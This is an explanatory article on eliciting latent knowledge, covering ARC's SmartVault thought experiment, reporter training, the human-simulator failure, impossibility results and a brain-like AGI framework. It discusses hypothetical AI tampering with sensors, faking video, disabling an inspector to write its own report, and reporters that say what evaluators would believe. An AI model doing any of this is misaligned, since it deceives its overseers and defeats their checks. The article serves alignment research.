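# Eliciting latent knowledge in model-based agents and brain-like AGI

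## The original setting: a planner, a learned world model and a camera

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts that its human questioners cannot observe. Its best-known example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on getting powerful AI systems to do what people want. ARC's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

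"Latent" means hidden from whoever is asking. The AI need not observe the fact directly either, as long as it can infer it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which restates the problem formally, gives the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to an operator. Both receive the same data, but the operator can't interpret the laser points, while the drone's software may have a good estimate of the size and shape of everything nearby.

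ARC's example is an AI that has learned to predict what a camera will show after various actions. It plans by searching for actions whose predicted video looks good. Some video looks good only because something has gone wrong with the camera, and the AI's predictions may depend on that problem even though the video never shows it.

Brain-like AGI is a separate idea that shares much of this machinery. It is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (an AI that can figure things out and get things done as broadly as people can) built on the learning principles of the human brain, whether its programmers copy those principles from neuroscience or arrive at them independently. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks these principles are a form of model-based reinforcement learning, as is the method behind ARC's planner. In Byrnes's account, learned components called Thought Assessors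 score whatever the agent is currently thinking.

### Model-based reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes what happens and collects numerical rewards. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour with a high expected total, E[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A model-free agent learns a policy that maps its current observation directly to an action. It learns by doing more of whatever has earned reward before. It may pick up plenty of information about the world, but it has no separate part that predicts what an action would lead to.

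A model-based agent does have such a part, the world model (ARC's word is "predictor"). It takes the observations so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the agent will observe. A scoring function V then scores the prediction. The planner tries many candidate sequences and picks the one with the best score. In symbols, if x̂(a) is the predicted stream of observations for action sequence a, the planner looks for the a that maximises V(x̂(a)).

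*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) breaks the typical world model into four learned functions. An encoder compresses the observation x_t into a compact set of variables z_t. A recurrent update computes a memory h_t from the previous memory, the previous z and the previous action. A dynamics function predicts the next z from the memory, and a decoder turns the memory and z back into a predicted observation. To imagine a future, the agent encodes one real observation, then repeatedly picks an action, updates the memory, predicts the next z and decodes it, with no further input from its sensors.

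The memory and z together make up the latent state, where "latent" means internal to the model. The latent state can hold things that no single camera frame shows, such as what went behind a door ten seconds ago. Agents in the Dreamer family, as Oh describes them, have another function that predicts reward directly from the latent state, so they can evaluate an imagined future without decoding it into a picture. ARC's agent scores the picture instead, which is how its problems start.

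### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building with a diamond inside and many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators well enough to protect the diamond, so an AI operates them.

The AI's world model takes the camera footage so far, plus a possible sequence of actuator commands, and outputs the footage that would follow. People watch these predicted videos and rate them. They can do this even when the commands are far too complicated for them to follow, because all they have to judge is how things look. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and the planner searches for the commands whose predicted video should get the best one. Then the SmartVault carries them out. (A realistic system would alternate between acting and replanning, and would probably use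 further learned models to guide its search. Each of those could have latent knowledge of its own. Christiano and colleagues leave them out to keep the picture simple.)

Suppose a burglar gets in. One sequence of commands traps the burglar at the door, and the diamond stays on its pedestal. Another lets the burglar take the diamond and slides a picture of it in front of the lens. The world model correctly predicts that either sequence will produce video of a diamond on a pedestal. The search ranks plans by their predicted video, and both videos get a high rating, so the planner may choose either plan. It can choose to fake the video without malice or any goal involving cameras.

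Planners in current research systems also settle on bad plans that score well, but for a different reason. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied several publicly available world models in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. In each of 30 rounds, their standard planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted scores (roughly, how close the predicted outcome is to a goal image), and draws the next round's sequences around those. On one task, made up of 148 problems in which the agent must get through a door between two rooms, the plan's success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% by round 30, while its predicted score kept improving. The longer search had found sequences that the model wrongly predicted would work.

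The SmartVault's world model makes no such error. It predicts the video correctly, but the video is misleading. Tian and colleagues add a check that infers actions from the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones, which raised success on the door task to 76%. Such a check should not help with a covered lens, because the commands that cover the lens really do lead to the states that the model predicts.

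### Why the world model has to represent the tampering

ARC's scenario gives some reason for hope because the missing information already exists inside the machine. Christiano and colleagues argue that the world model must have some internal trace of the picture in front of the lens, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show once the picture hid the room.

They illustrate this with a toy world model that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Some variables stand for the commands and the two stretches of video, before and after. Others stand for what happens in between, such as where the burglar is, what voltage a wire carries, and whether the diamond is in the room. The model fixes the commands and the first stretch of video, then infers the probable values of everything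 else, including the second stretch. If it predicts a diamond on screen because a burglar will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to appear somewhere among the inferred values. In one variation, the burglar puts up a fake screen, which rips some time after the theft. To predict the rip, the model needs to have kept track of the screen.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same point by arguing that a model that predicts camera footage has to model both the world and the camera.

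A model that had merely memorised which picture follows which commands would get one video right without representing a burglar anywhere. Christiano and colleagues accept that real predictors will be messy and will sometimes rely on heuristics and correlations. But memorisation can't plausibly explain accurate predictions across a huge range of commands the model has never seen. Friedl and colleagues also cite a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent which acts optimally under every change to its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. Real systems meet that condition approximately at best, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a given model represents a given burglary, but it gives some support to the general claim that a good predictor has to represent what is happening.

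### Why not install more cameras?

Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want safety to depend on them. A more sophisticated version of a plan that fools one camera may fool twenty that watch each other, and whether it can is a matter of luck with the particular system. ARC wants training methods that work in the worst case, however capable the AI becomes. A human inspector who visits the vault is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

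They also dislike that, under the sensor approach, the owner keeps buying equipment to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system while that system searches for plans that get past the equipment.

New instruments can make hidden facts visible. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. But they doubt that instruments will ever reveal every fact of interest.

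A more drastic response would be to avoid AI that picks incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone will build such systems anyway if they turn out to be very effective. So they propose adding a component, the reporter, that would read the world model's latent state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The difficulty, which takes up most of ARC's report, is that training might produce a reporter that gives the answers a person watching the video would believe, instead of one that translates the model's own information. If the reporter did answer honestly, the people rating plans could reject every plan that got a "no" without understanding how the trick worked.

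### What it means to say that the model knows

All this leans on the word "know", and Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of it. They offer a list of features that, taken together, they would accept as compelling evidence. Suppose that the AI gives answer A to a question about some fact Z, when A′ was the better answer. The AI knew better if:

- The question is unambiguously about something out in the world, both in this case and in the relevant training examples. Whether the diamond is in the room qualifies.
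- A and A′ are very different. "Yes" and "no" are. Two estimates of the diamond's weight that differ by less than the uncertainty are not.
- Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand those effects.
- The AI understands how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly where people could judge for themselves, provided that training rewarded it for doing so.
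- Z matters to the AI's training task, in the sense that the best outputs would change if Z did.
- Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks Z, and the AI does better at its task because of that.
- In this particular case the same feature is doing the work. The AI's outputs score much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than they would in a world where A was the better answer.

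The last two items matter most, since they concern the computation and not just the behaviour, but they are also the hardest to apply. Christiano and colleagues say that they don't know how to test for the features in an arbitrary case, that an AI might know something without having all of them, and that humans have to make the final judgement. They argue that the definition hasn't mattered yet, because people can recognise the failures in their counterexamples without a theory of knowledge. In these counterexamples, the model predicts every visible consequence of a theft while answering that no theft occurred.

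Friedl and colleagues define honesty, but not knowledge. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model M^A, and call an answer y to a question about variable Y honest if no other value is more probable under M^A: Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes) for every alternative ŷ. This definition is exact, but it assumes that the agent's model contains the same variables as the questions, including one for "diamond in the room". ARC's central difficulty is that the agent's model may not contain such a variable.

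### Narrow elicitation

ARC also limits the problem to questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was going on. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation, and ARC later called such questions "straightforward".

A question about a chair is one example that falls within the restriction. An AI might describe the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields, with no concept of a chair as one lasting object. Someone asks it whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should say yes, even though it doesn't describe the world in those terms. If someone secretly swapped the chair for a look-alike, it would be unambiguously wrong for the AI to say that the chair had been there all along. A person can understand that the chair looks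 the same because someone chose a matching replacement, even if they couldn't understand how the swap was done.

If an AI assembled a strawberry from scratch on a plate, the question "Is that really a strawberry?" would have no clear answer, because people have never had to decide which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries. ARC doesn't require a reporter to give any particular reply to that question. But it is still fair to ask where the object came from, and a reporter that said it grew on a strawberry plant would fail.

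Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough. If an AI can keep people safe while they work out what they want, it doesn't have to decide the hard cases, and if it has become debatable whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. They acknowledge that narrow elicitation doesn't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people can't understand. An AI could therefore nudge someone's values over several years, and an honest narrow reporter might have nothing to report. They sketch a separate remedy but call it far from finished.

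### How far the problem belongs to model-based agents

Christiano and colleagues introduce the SmartVault, a model-based agent, under the words "model-based RL", but their formal statement of the ELK problem, in an appendix, applies much more broadly. It starts from any architecture, any loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimise) and an optimisation algorithm that trains the architecture on that loss. Their examples include predicting video, predicting the labels that people put on images, and reinforcement learning in a real environment.

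A solution must supply a modified architecture that does the original job and can then answer a question in natural language, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The new model must run about as fast as the old one and perform about as well when nobody asks it anything. It must never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. ARC limits the extra computation and loss of performance to remove the incentive to use the version that doesn't report what it knows. These conditions don't mention a planner or a camera. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say they chose a predictive model as the cleanest case and that the problem carries over "almost verbatim to model-free RL agents". Friedl and colleagues also pose the problem for an agent, but note that their results hold for systems that are not agents.

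The 2021 report also discusses language models, which later researchers used to study the problem. Christiano and colleagues present them as the most concrete illustration of an ontology mismatch, in which a person and a model represent the world using different sets of concepts. They write that someone looking inside a large language model finds some structures that make sense and many that don't. As such models improve, it may become less and less clear whether they are expressing their own beliefs or just predicting what a person would say.

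A world model used only for forecasting will encounter a tampered camera only as often as tampering happens. A planner that searches the model's forecasts for the best-looking one may select forecasts that look good for the wrong reasons, such as tampering. *Conditioning Predictive Models* agrees that using such a model for direct planning would probably require access to its latent knowledge, but it treats planning as one use among many and asks whether another use could be both safe and competitive without that access. Failing to elicit latent knowledge therefore does the most obvious damage when a planner uses the model, but the definition of the problem doesn't depend on having a planner.

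ARC's setting leaves out one difficulty that model-based agents could face. Earlier writers on ontology identification, the task of finding which parts of a model's ontology correspond to given human concepts, worried about agents whose concepts change as they learn, so that a goal stated in the old concepts loses its meaning. Christiano and colleagues set that problem aside and consider a generative model trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step. They mention that the SmartVault's predictor might need several rounds of training, on increasingly sophisticated plans, but say in a footnote that they won't discuss the complications and don't expect them to affect their analysis.

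## How the reporter is trained and why it may copy human judgement

ARC's starting proposal, which most engineers would try first, is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently and hope that it answers the others honestly too. Christiano and colleagues picture the world model as a network that infers what is happening and then predicts a video from those inferences. The reporter is a second output of the network, based on the same inferences.

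To get suitable examples, the owner of the SmartVault could let a weak AI operate it for a while. The weak AI might sometimes interfere with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone watching would notice. Christiano and colleagues find the hope plausible at first sight, because the most natural way to answer a question may be to put into words what the world model already represents. But they think it could fail, for a reason that is easiest to see in the loss that trains the reporter.

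### Training the world model

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues make the design concrete with a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that learns to compress data into a list of internal numbers and to rebuild the data from them. Each training example has an earlier observation b, a set of commands a, and an outcome o, which is the video that followed. The list of internal numbers, z, is the latent state. Training adjusts three functions together:

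- The prior, p(z | b, a), gives a probability distribution over z before the model has seen the outcome. It represents what the model expects to happen.
- The posterior, q(z | b, a, o), gives a distribution over z after the model has also seen the outcome. It represents what the model thinks did happen.
- The decoder, d(o | z), gives the probability of each possible outcome video if z describes the world.

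The standard loss for one example is

L = KL(q ‖ p) − E[log d(o | z)], where z comes from the posterior q.

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is the average of log(q/p) under q, and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that z records only whether a burglar took the diamond. If the prior gives theft a 50% chance, and a rip in a fake screen raises that to 99%, the divergence is about 0.92 bits. The model can reduce this divergence by predicting the theft better from b and a.

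The second term rewards the model when the decoder gives the real video a high probability. The divergence term balances it. Without the divergence, the posterior could copy the whole video into z, and the prior would never learn to predict it. But z could be empty if the divergence were the only term. The negative of the whole loss, averaged over draws of z, is called the variational lower bound because it can never exceed the log-probability that the model gives to the real outcome.

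Christiano and colleagues say they use this standard bound, but their pseudocode differs from it. The pseudocode draws z from the prior when it scores the decoder, and it measures the divergence in the opposite direction. Taken literally, this would train the posterior not to depend on the outcome, because matching the prior would bring the divergence to zero and nothing else in the loss depends on the posterior. Their written explanation fits the standard bound, so the difference is probably a mistake.

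### Training the reporter

The reporter takes a question Q and a latent state z, and gives an answer A about the world that z describes. One round of training goes as follows. The program picks an example (b, a, o) from the dataset. A person looks at it and asks a question that they think has an unambiguous answer. The posterior supplies a z, the reporter answers, and the person scores the answer. Good answers get a loss of zero and bad ones get something higher. Over the whole dataset, the reporter's loss is

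L_R = E[ℓ(b, a, o, Q, A)], where A = R(Q, z) and z comes from q(z | b, a, o).

Here R is the reporter and ℓ is the person's score, which depends on the footage, the commands, the question and the answer. The score doesn't depend on z, because the person can't read z. So although the reporter has access to the model's information, it is shaped only by how its answers look to someone who has seen the footage and the commands.

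Each z represents one definite version of events, so the reporter can answer "yes" or "no" without giving a probability. If the model is uncertain whether the diamond is safe, it will produce some values of z in which the diamond is safe and others in which it isn't, and the owner can count the "yes" and "no" answers.

During planning, no outcome exists yet, so z has to come from the prior. The reporter therefore learns on latent states from the posterior but has to work on ones from the prior. The divergence term keeps the two distributions similar, but only for plans like those in the training data.

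### Two reporters from two Bayes nets

ARC tests a training strategy by looking for a counterexample, a possible world in which the strategy produces a bad reporter. The world doesn't have to be likely, because ARC is planning for the worst case. For the strategy above, Christiano and colleagues use the toy world model that reasons with a Bayes net, and suppose that people reason with a different Bayes net. A person watches both stretches of video, looks at the commands, infers probable values for all the other variables in their own net, and reads the answer off the variables the question is about.

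In this world, the reporter should translate the model's variables into the person's. Ideally, each variable in the person's net corresponds to some function of the variables in the model's net. For example, the person might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the model might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The reporter can search the points for the diamond and check which of the person's values matches its location. Once it has filled in the person's variables this way, it answers the question from them as the person would. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

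Another reporter, the human simulator, would ignore nearly everything in the model's net. It would take only the first stretch of video, the commands and the predicted second stretch, and fill in the person's variables with what the person would conclude from them. The direct translator fills in those variables with what the person should believe. If a burglar has slid a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

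Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't define in general which functions count as correct translation. Their intuition is that the model's variables and the person's variables both correspond to reality in some way, and that translation should go from one to the other by way of reality. They give an example in which the right translation is obvious, to show that their argument doesn't depend on having a general definition.

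The example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The model has learned the rules and tracks individual cells. People see only the total number of live cells in large blocks of the grid. They explain the totals with objects, such as one they call D, which has size five and moves diagonally. D is in fact a particular pattern of five cells. Suppose each reporter is asked how likely it is that a D is at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up D's pattern and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator takes each history, computes the totals that people would have seen, and reports how likely people would then think it was that a D was there. Christiano and colleagues write out both reporters as short programs, which shows that both exist.

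### Why the loss doesn't separate them

Suppose the model has correctly worked out what happened in every training example. The direct translator then always gives the true answer. The human simulator always gives the person's answer, if z retains the footage and whatever a person would use from the commands. The loss is measured against the person's answer, so the human simulator gets a loss of zero on every example, while the direct translator gets zero whenever the person is right.

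| What happened | Person's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the video shows the diamond | Yes | Yes, no loss | Yes, no loss |
| A clumsy theft that the video shows | No | No, no loss | No, no loss |
| A hidden theft that got into the training data | Yes (mistaken) | No, penalised | Yes, no loss |
| A hidden theft after training | Nobody checks | No | Yes |

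If the training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, the two reporters have exactly the same loss. More data of the same kind won't help, because the reporters agree on every example. A single example like the one in the third row gives the human simulator the lower loss. Careful labelling can prevent that, but it still leaves the two reporters with equal loss.

Researchers disagree about how serious human mistakes are compared with the tie. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had discussed much the same failure earlier, expected mistakes to defeat training for sufficiently powerful AI, because the best predictor of the labels will always include a model of the person who produced them. Christiano and colleagues put less weight on mistakes. They reason that if training had a built-in tendency to find the direct translator when the data were perfect, it would also tolerate a small number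 of errors. The acceptable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If it needs 10,000 examples, any rate well below 1 in 10,000 would do, but if it needs a billion, getting them all right would require a rate of about one in a billion.

They also suggest a more forgiving score. Someone generates an alternative answer A′, and the reporter's answer A gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than A′ and 0 otherwise. If the reporter had to match human answers exactly, every quirk of phrasing would favour the human simulator. With the forgiving score, only humans' confident mistakes still do.

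With perfect labels, the outcome depends on which reporter gradient descent tends to find, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which that is. Either reporter could be the simpler program. The human simulator has to model human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only definitions of human concepts and can reuse the world model's inferences. But a world model that predicts people's behaviour already contains a model of human reasoning, which the reporter may be able to borrow. The direct translator's definitions can also become very long. In the Game of Life, it has to store the full cell pattern of every object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules that people use to describe how objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator is the shorter program for large enough objects. ARC's proposals for better data and for penalties on bad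 reporters all try to make training favour the direct translator.

### Do trained models copy their supervisors' mistakes?

The counterexample shows that training could produce a human simulator. Experiments on language models give some indication of how readily models copy mistakes, although they use a weaker model in place of the person. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned large pretrained models on labels from smaller ones. Given unlimited data, the large models should learn to imitate the smaller ones perfectly, including their mistakes, but with limited data they often did better than their supervisors.

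The large model agreed with its supervisor on a larger share of test questions than the supervisor got right, so it must still have copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the large model was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap between the supervisor and a large model trained on correct labels. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which are not available in ELK.

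Encouragingly, larger models agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though all of them were trained to imitate those supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty reproducing the errors of other pretrained models, but warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Their large models had never learned to imitate the small ones during pretraining, whereas a future model trained on human data will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

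Later theory makes this worry more exact. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that are linear in their training labels, such as linear regression on fixed features, and measure mistakes by squared error. In the simplest case, they split the supervisor's error e into a part that the student's features can represent, Pe, and a part that they can't. The student's error is then

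R = A + ‖Pe‖²,

where A is the error that the student would make even with correct labels. The student inherits the part that it can represent in full and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The only difference is whether the largest part of the supervisors' error falls outside what the student can represent.

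Li and Cai don't apply this to ELK, but it suggests that the risk of the reporter copying human judgement depends on what the latent state contains. If the state describes how a scene looks to people as clearly as it describes the scene itself, the reporter can represent human mistakes well and would filter out very few of them. Other explanations of why students outperform their supervisors give little more reason to expect the reporter to avoid these mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual ones: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training includes stronger pressure towards simple solutions, or training stops before it has absorbed all the errors. It also raises the question of whether a student needs any such advantage. Greater capacity doesn't stop the reporter from simulating a person, and stopping training early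 helps only if human mistakes take longer to learn than the truth.

Unlabelled data also cannot show whether the student has improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds that look identical without correct labels. The student does better than its supervisor in one and worse in the other. Any procedure for telling which world it is in will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however much unlabelled data it uses.

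### When correct feedback rewards honesty

Friedl and colleagues prove related results for ELK itself. They represent the problem with causal influence diagrams, which show variables as nodes and causal links as arrows. Each node stands for a fact about the environment, an agent's decision, or a reward (also called utility). An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides.

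In their main example, an AI reads a weather report with three measurements and answers questions about the weather. One question is whether the sun was shining, which the report doesn't mention. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it. The developers don't observe sunshine either, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. They can reward answers based only on what they can see, just as the person scoring ARC's reporter can judge its answers only by the video and the commands.

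An answer is truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it reports the value that the agent considers most probable. A football referee can be honest without being truthful. Suppose the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee makes a false call because he believes them on the one occasion when they are wrong. His call is still honest. Another referee also makes an honest but false call if he wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules their correct report.

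If an infallible video review checked every call afterwards and rewarded the correct ones, both referees would have an incentive to be honest. The expected reward for giving answer y is the probability, according to the referee's own beliefs, that y is true. The referee maximises it by giving the answer they consider most probable, which is by definition the honest answer. This works even if the developers can't see the agent's beliefs, as long as they have a way to check the facts.

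Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful behaviour are identical under certain conditions. The agent's observations must be enough to determine the answer, and the agent must perform close to optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem that such an agent has learned the environment's causal structure, so that theorem's conditions must hold too. The best policy must depend on how the environment behaves, and the agent's decision must not affect anything else that affects its reward. An AI that only answers questions can satisfy the last condition, but the SmartVault's planner can't, because its commands earn their reward by changing what happens in the room.

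Economists have long had methods for getting people to reveal what they believe or want. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, your best strategy is to bid exactly what the object is worth to you. These methods work because someone hands over the object or the money each time. But ELK has to produce an agent that stays honest after training, when honesty no longer brings a reward.

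### The 2026 impossibility theorem

In practice the evaluator, which may be a person or another checking mechanism, will be fallible. Friedl and colleagues suppose that it rewards answers that match its own best guess. They call an agent that predicts this guess an "evaluation simulator", a broader term than ARC's "human simulator".

Friedl and colleagues treat mistakes during training separately. If the mistakes are random, the agent can't predict them, and its best policy may still be to report what it believes. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator, because it gets more reward for giving the evaluator's answer than for giving the true one.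 Showing that this answer is also dishonest requires showing that the agent knows the answer is wrong. For that, the proof uses the earlier result about capable agents, which requires good performance under many changes to the environment and not just in training.

Their main theorem deals with perfect feedback. It assumes that:

- training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the training conditions;
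- it does make mistakes in some condition outside training; and
- the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in all the training conditions.

The theorem concludes that the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares the goal of giving the answer that is most probably true with the goal of giving the answer that the evaluator will accept. The evaluator is right in every training condition, so the same answers achieve both goals during training. An agent that always seeks the evaluator's approval therefore performs optimally throughout training by either standard, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. This agent gives the wrong answer in the condition where the evaluator is wrong. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every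 label is correct, training doesn't determine whether the AI has learned to predict correctness or the engineer's opinion, and the two will differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot.

The theorem depends on the assumption of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. It shows that perfect labels can't by themselves rule out a simulator, but it doesn't estimate how likely one is. A training method might find honest agents 99% of the time and still satisfy the theorem. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can provide certainty, but this also requires the indifference assumption. If developers had good reason to believe that their training algorithm favours honest agents among those that behave equally well, the theorem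 would not apply to it.

Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to examine more than the reporter's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues define an agent purely by what it does in each situation, so their definition makes no distinction between a reporter that translates the latent state and one that reconstructs the video and simulates a viewer, as long as both give the same answers. Developers who could see the difference inside the network could reject the simulator before it gave a wrong answer. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal computation, to provide feedback during training. This would require a way to tell what the internal computation represents. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if a single neuron appeared to track whether the diamond is in the room, it might really track whether a person would think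 so.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, which makes translation trivial. Their theorem shows that the honest agent and the simulator still tie in this case. It doesn't address how much harder the problem becomes when translation is difficult.

### What search does to a rare flaw

A reporter that fails only in rare cases may be good enough, depending on how the system chooses its plans. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 tampers with the camera undetectably, and that these plans get the best scores because the AI fully controls what the video shows.

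A system that draws one plan at random and carries it out will tamper with probability 0.01%. A planner that examines N independent plans and picks the best will tamper if at least one of them does, which has probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N.

For 10,000 plans this is about 63%. For 100,000 plans it is about 99.995%, and the planner can expect to come across ten tampering plans along the way. The flaw is as rare as before, but the planner now finds it almost every time. (Real planners don't draw their plans independently. They usually concentrate on the neighbourhood of plans that have scored well, which could lead them to a high-scoring flaw sooner.)

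An honest reporter would let the owner reject all ten plans. A human simulator would approve every one, because the plans fool the person it simulates. Suppose the reporter is mostly honest but misses 1 tampering plan in 100 at random. Then only 1 in a million of all plans is a tampering plan that gets past it. The chance of meeting at least one is still about 9.5% with 100,000 plans, and it is back to 99.995% with ten million. Searching a hundred times as many plans therefore cancels a hundredfold improvement in the reporter. This helps explain why ARC is not satisfied with a reporter that is right in nearly all cases.

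Existing planners select for errors in the world model in much the same way. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of planner, world model and task. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. On two tasks, they compared the model's predictions for the working and failing plans. The failing plan had the better predicted score in all 61 cases on one task and all 21 on the other. The predicted score was also barely better than a coin toss for judging whether a plan would work.

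Search can also take the reporter far from its training examples, because the reporter reads the world model's latent states. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how optimising a sequence of actions drives a world model into latent states that were rare or absent in training, where its predictions become unreliable. The paper's remedy is to collect the trajectories that the planner produces, correct them, and train the world model on the results. This works because researchers can find out where the actions really lead. For the reporter, the corresponding step would be to have people label the planner's most sophisticated plans, which are the ones people are least able to judge.

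## Where a reporter would attach in a brain-like AGI

ARC has to add a reporter to the SmartVault's AI, because no part of the original design reads the latent state and describes it in human terms. Byrnes's picture of a brain-like AGI already includes components called Thought Assessors that read the agent's internal state. A Thought Assessor trained on human labels would be close to a reporter and could fail in much the same way. Byrnes bases this picture on a theory of how the brain works, parts of which other scientists dispute.

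### A world model without labels

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AGI (revised January 2026), applies the phrase to anything that starts out useless to the animal and becomes useful only by learning during the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random initial weights and an empty flash drive both learn from scratch in this sense. The genes may still specify the learning algorithm and the large-scale wiring.

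He proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch. He calls these regions the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which runs evolved rules encoded in the genome. *Two subsystems*, the next chapter, compares these rules, such as "when cold, get goosebumps", to the lines in a company's tax software that attach a certain form for a certain state.

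The two subsystems can't easily share concepts. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird, and makes them run. Byrnes argues that evolution couldn't have connected this escape response to the visual cortex instead. The cortex learns its own patterns from experience, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent birds. The genome also can't attach a reward directly to a learned concept such as debt or popularity.

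Like evolution, the programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to work with a learned world model whose contents are unlabelled. The model would hold a vast amount of information, from the usual colour of tyres to tricks for solving certain kinds of equation, and none of it would have labels because no human put it there. If the programmers wanted the AGI to cure Alzheimer's disease, they would have to find that concept in the world model, and early in training it might not exist yet. The mismatch between human and machine concepts, which ARC encountered when it tried to ask an AI questions, would therefore already make it hard to give a brain-like AGI a goal.

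### Following one thought through the loop

In Byrnes's account, the Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex, holds the world model and proposes what to do. A "thought" is whatever it is doing at a given moment, such as perceiving, remembering or planning. Sensory input and the world model both limit which thoughts are possible. Someone at a desk in Boston can't sincerely think they are diving off Madagascar, but they can decide to stand up or whistle a tune.

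Suppose someone is sitting downstairs and feels cold.

1. The Thought Generator produces the thought "I'll go and put on my sweater."
2. The Thought Assessors read the neural activity that makes up this thought. Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum, and each one predicts a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or the release of a stress hormone. One of them predicts valence, an overall judgement of how good the thought is. Their outputs form a "scorecard".
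3. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with information from its own senses, such as pain and hunger, and computes the actual valence. It has no concept of a sweater, but it can use the numbers on the scorecard.
4. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and starts to control behaviour. If it is negative, the Thought Generator drops the thought and produces another.
5. The Steering Subsystem also sends each assessor the value that it should have predicted a moment earlier. Byrnes calls this "ground truth in hindsight", and the assessor learns from it by supervised learning, the standard method of training a model on examples with known answers.

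Walking upstairs to get the sweater takes thirty seconds, and nothing pleasant happens in that time. The Steering Subsystem has no independent evidence about whether the plan is good, so it uses the valence assessor's guess, and the person keeps walking. Once the sweater is on, the Steering Subsystem detects warmth and overrides the guess with a value of its own.

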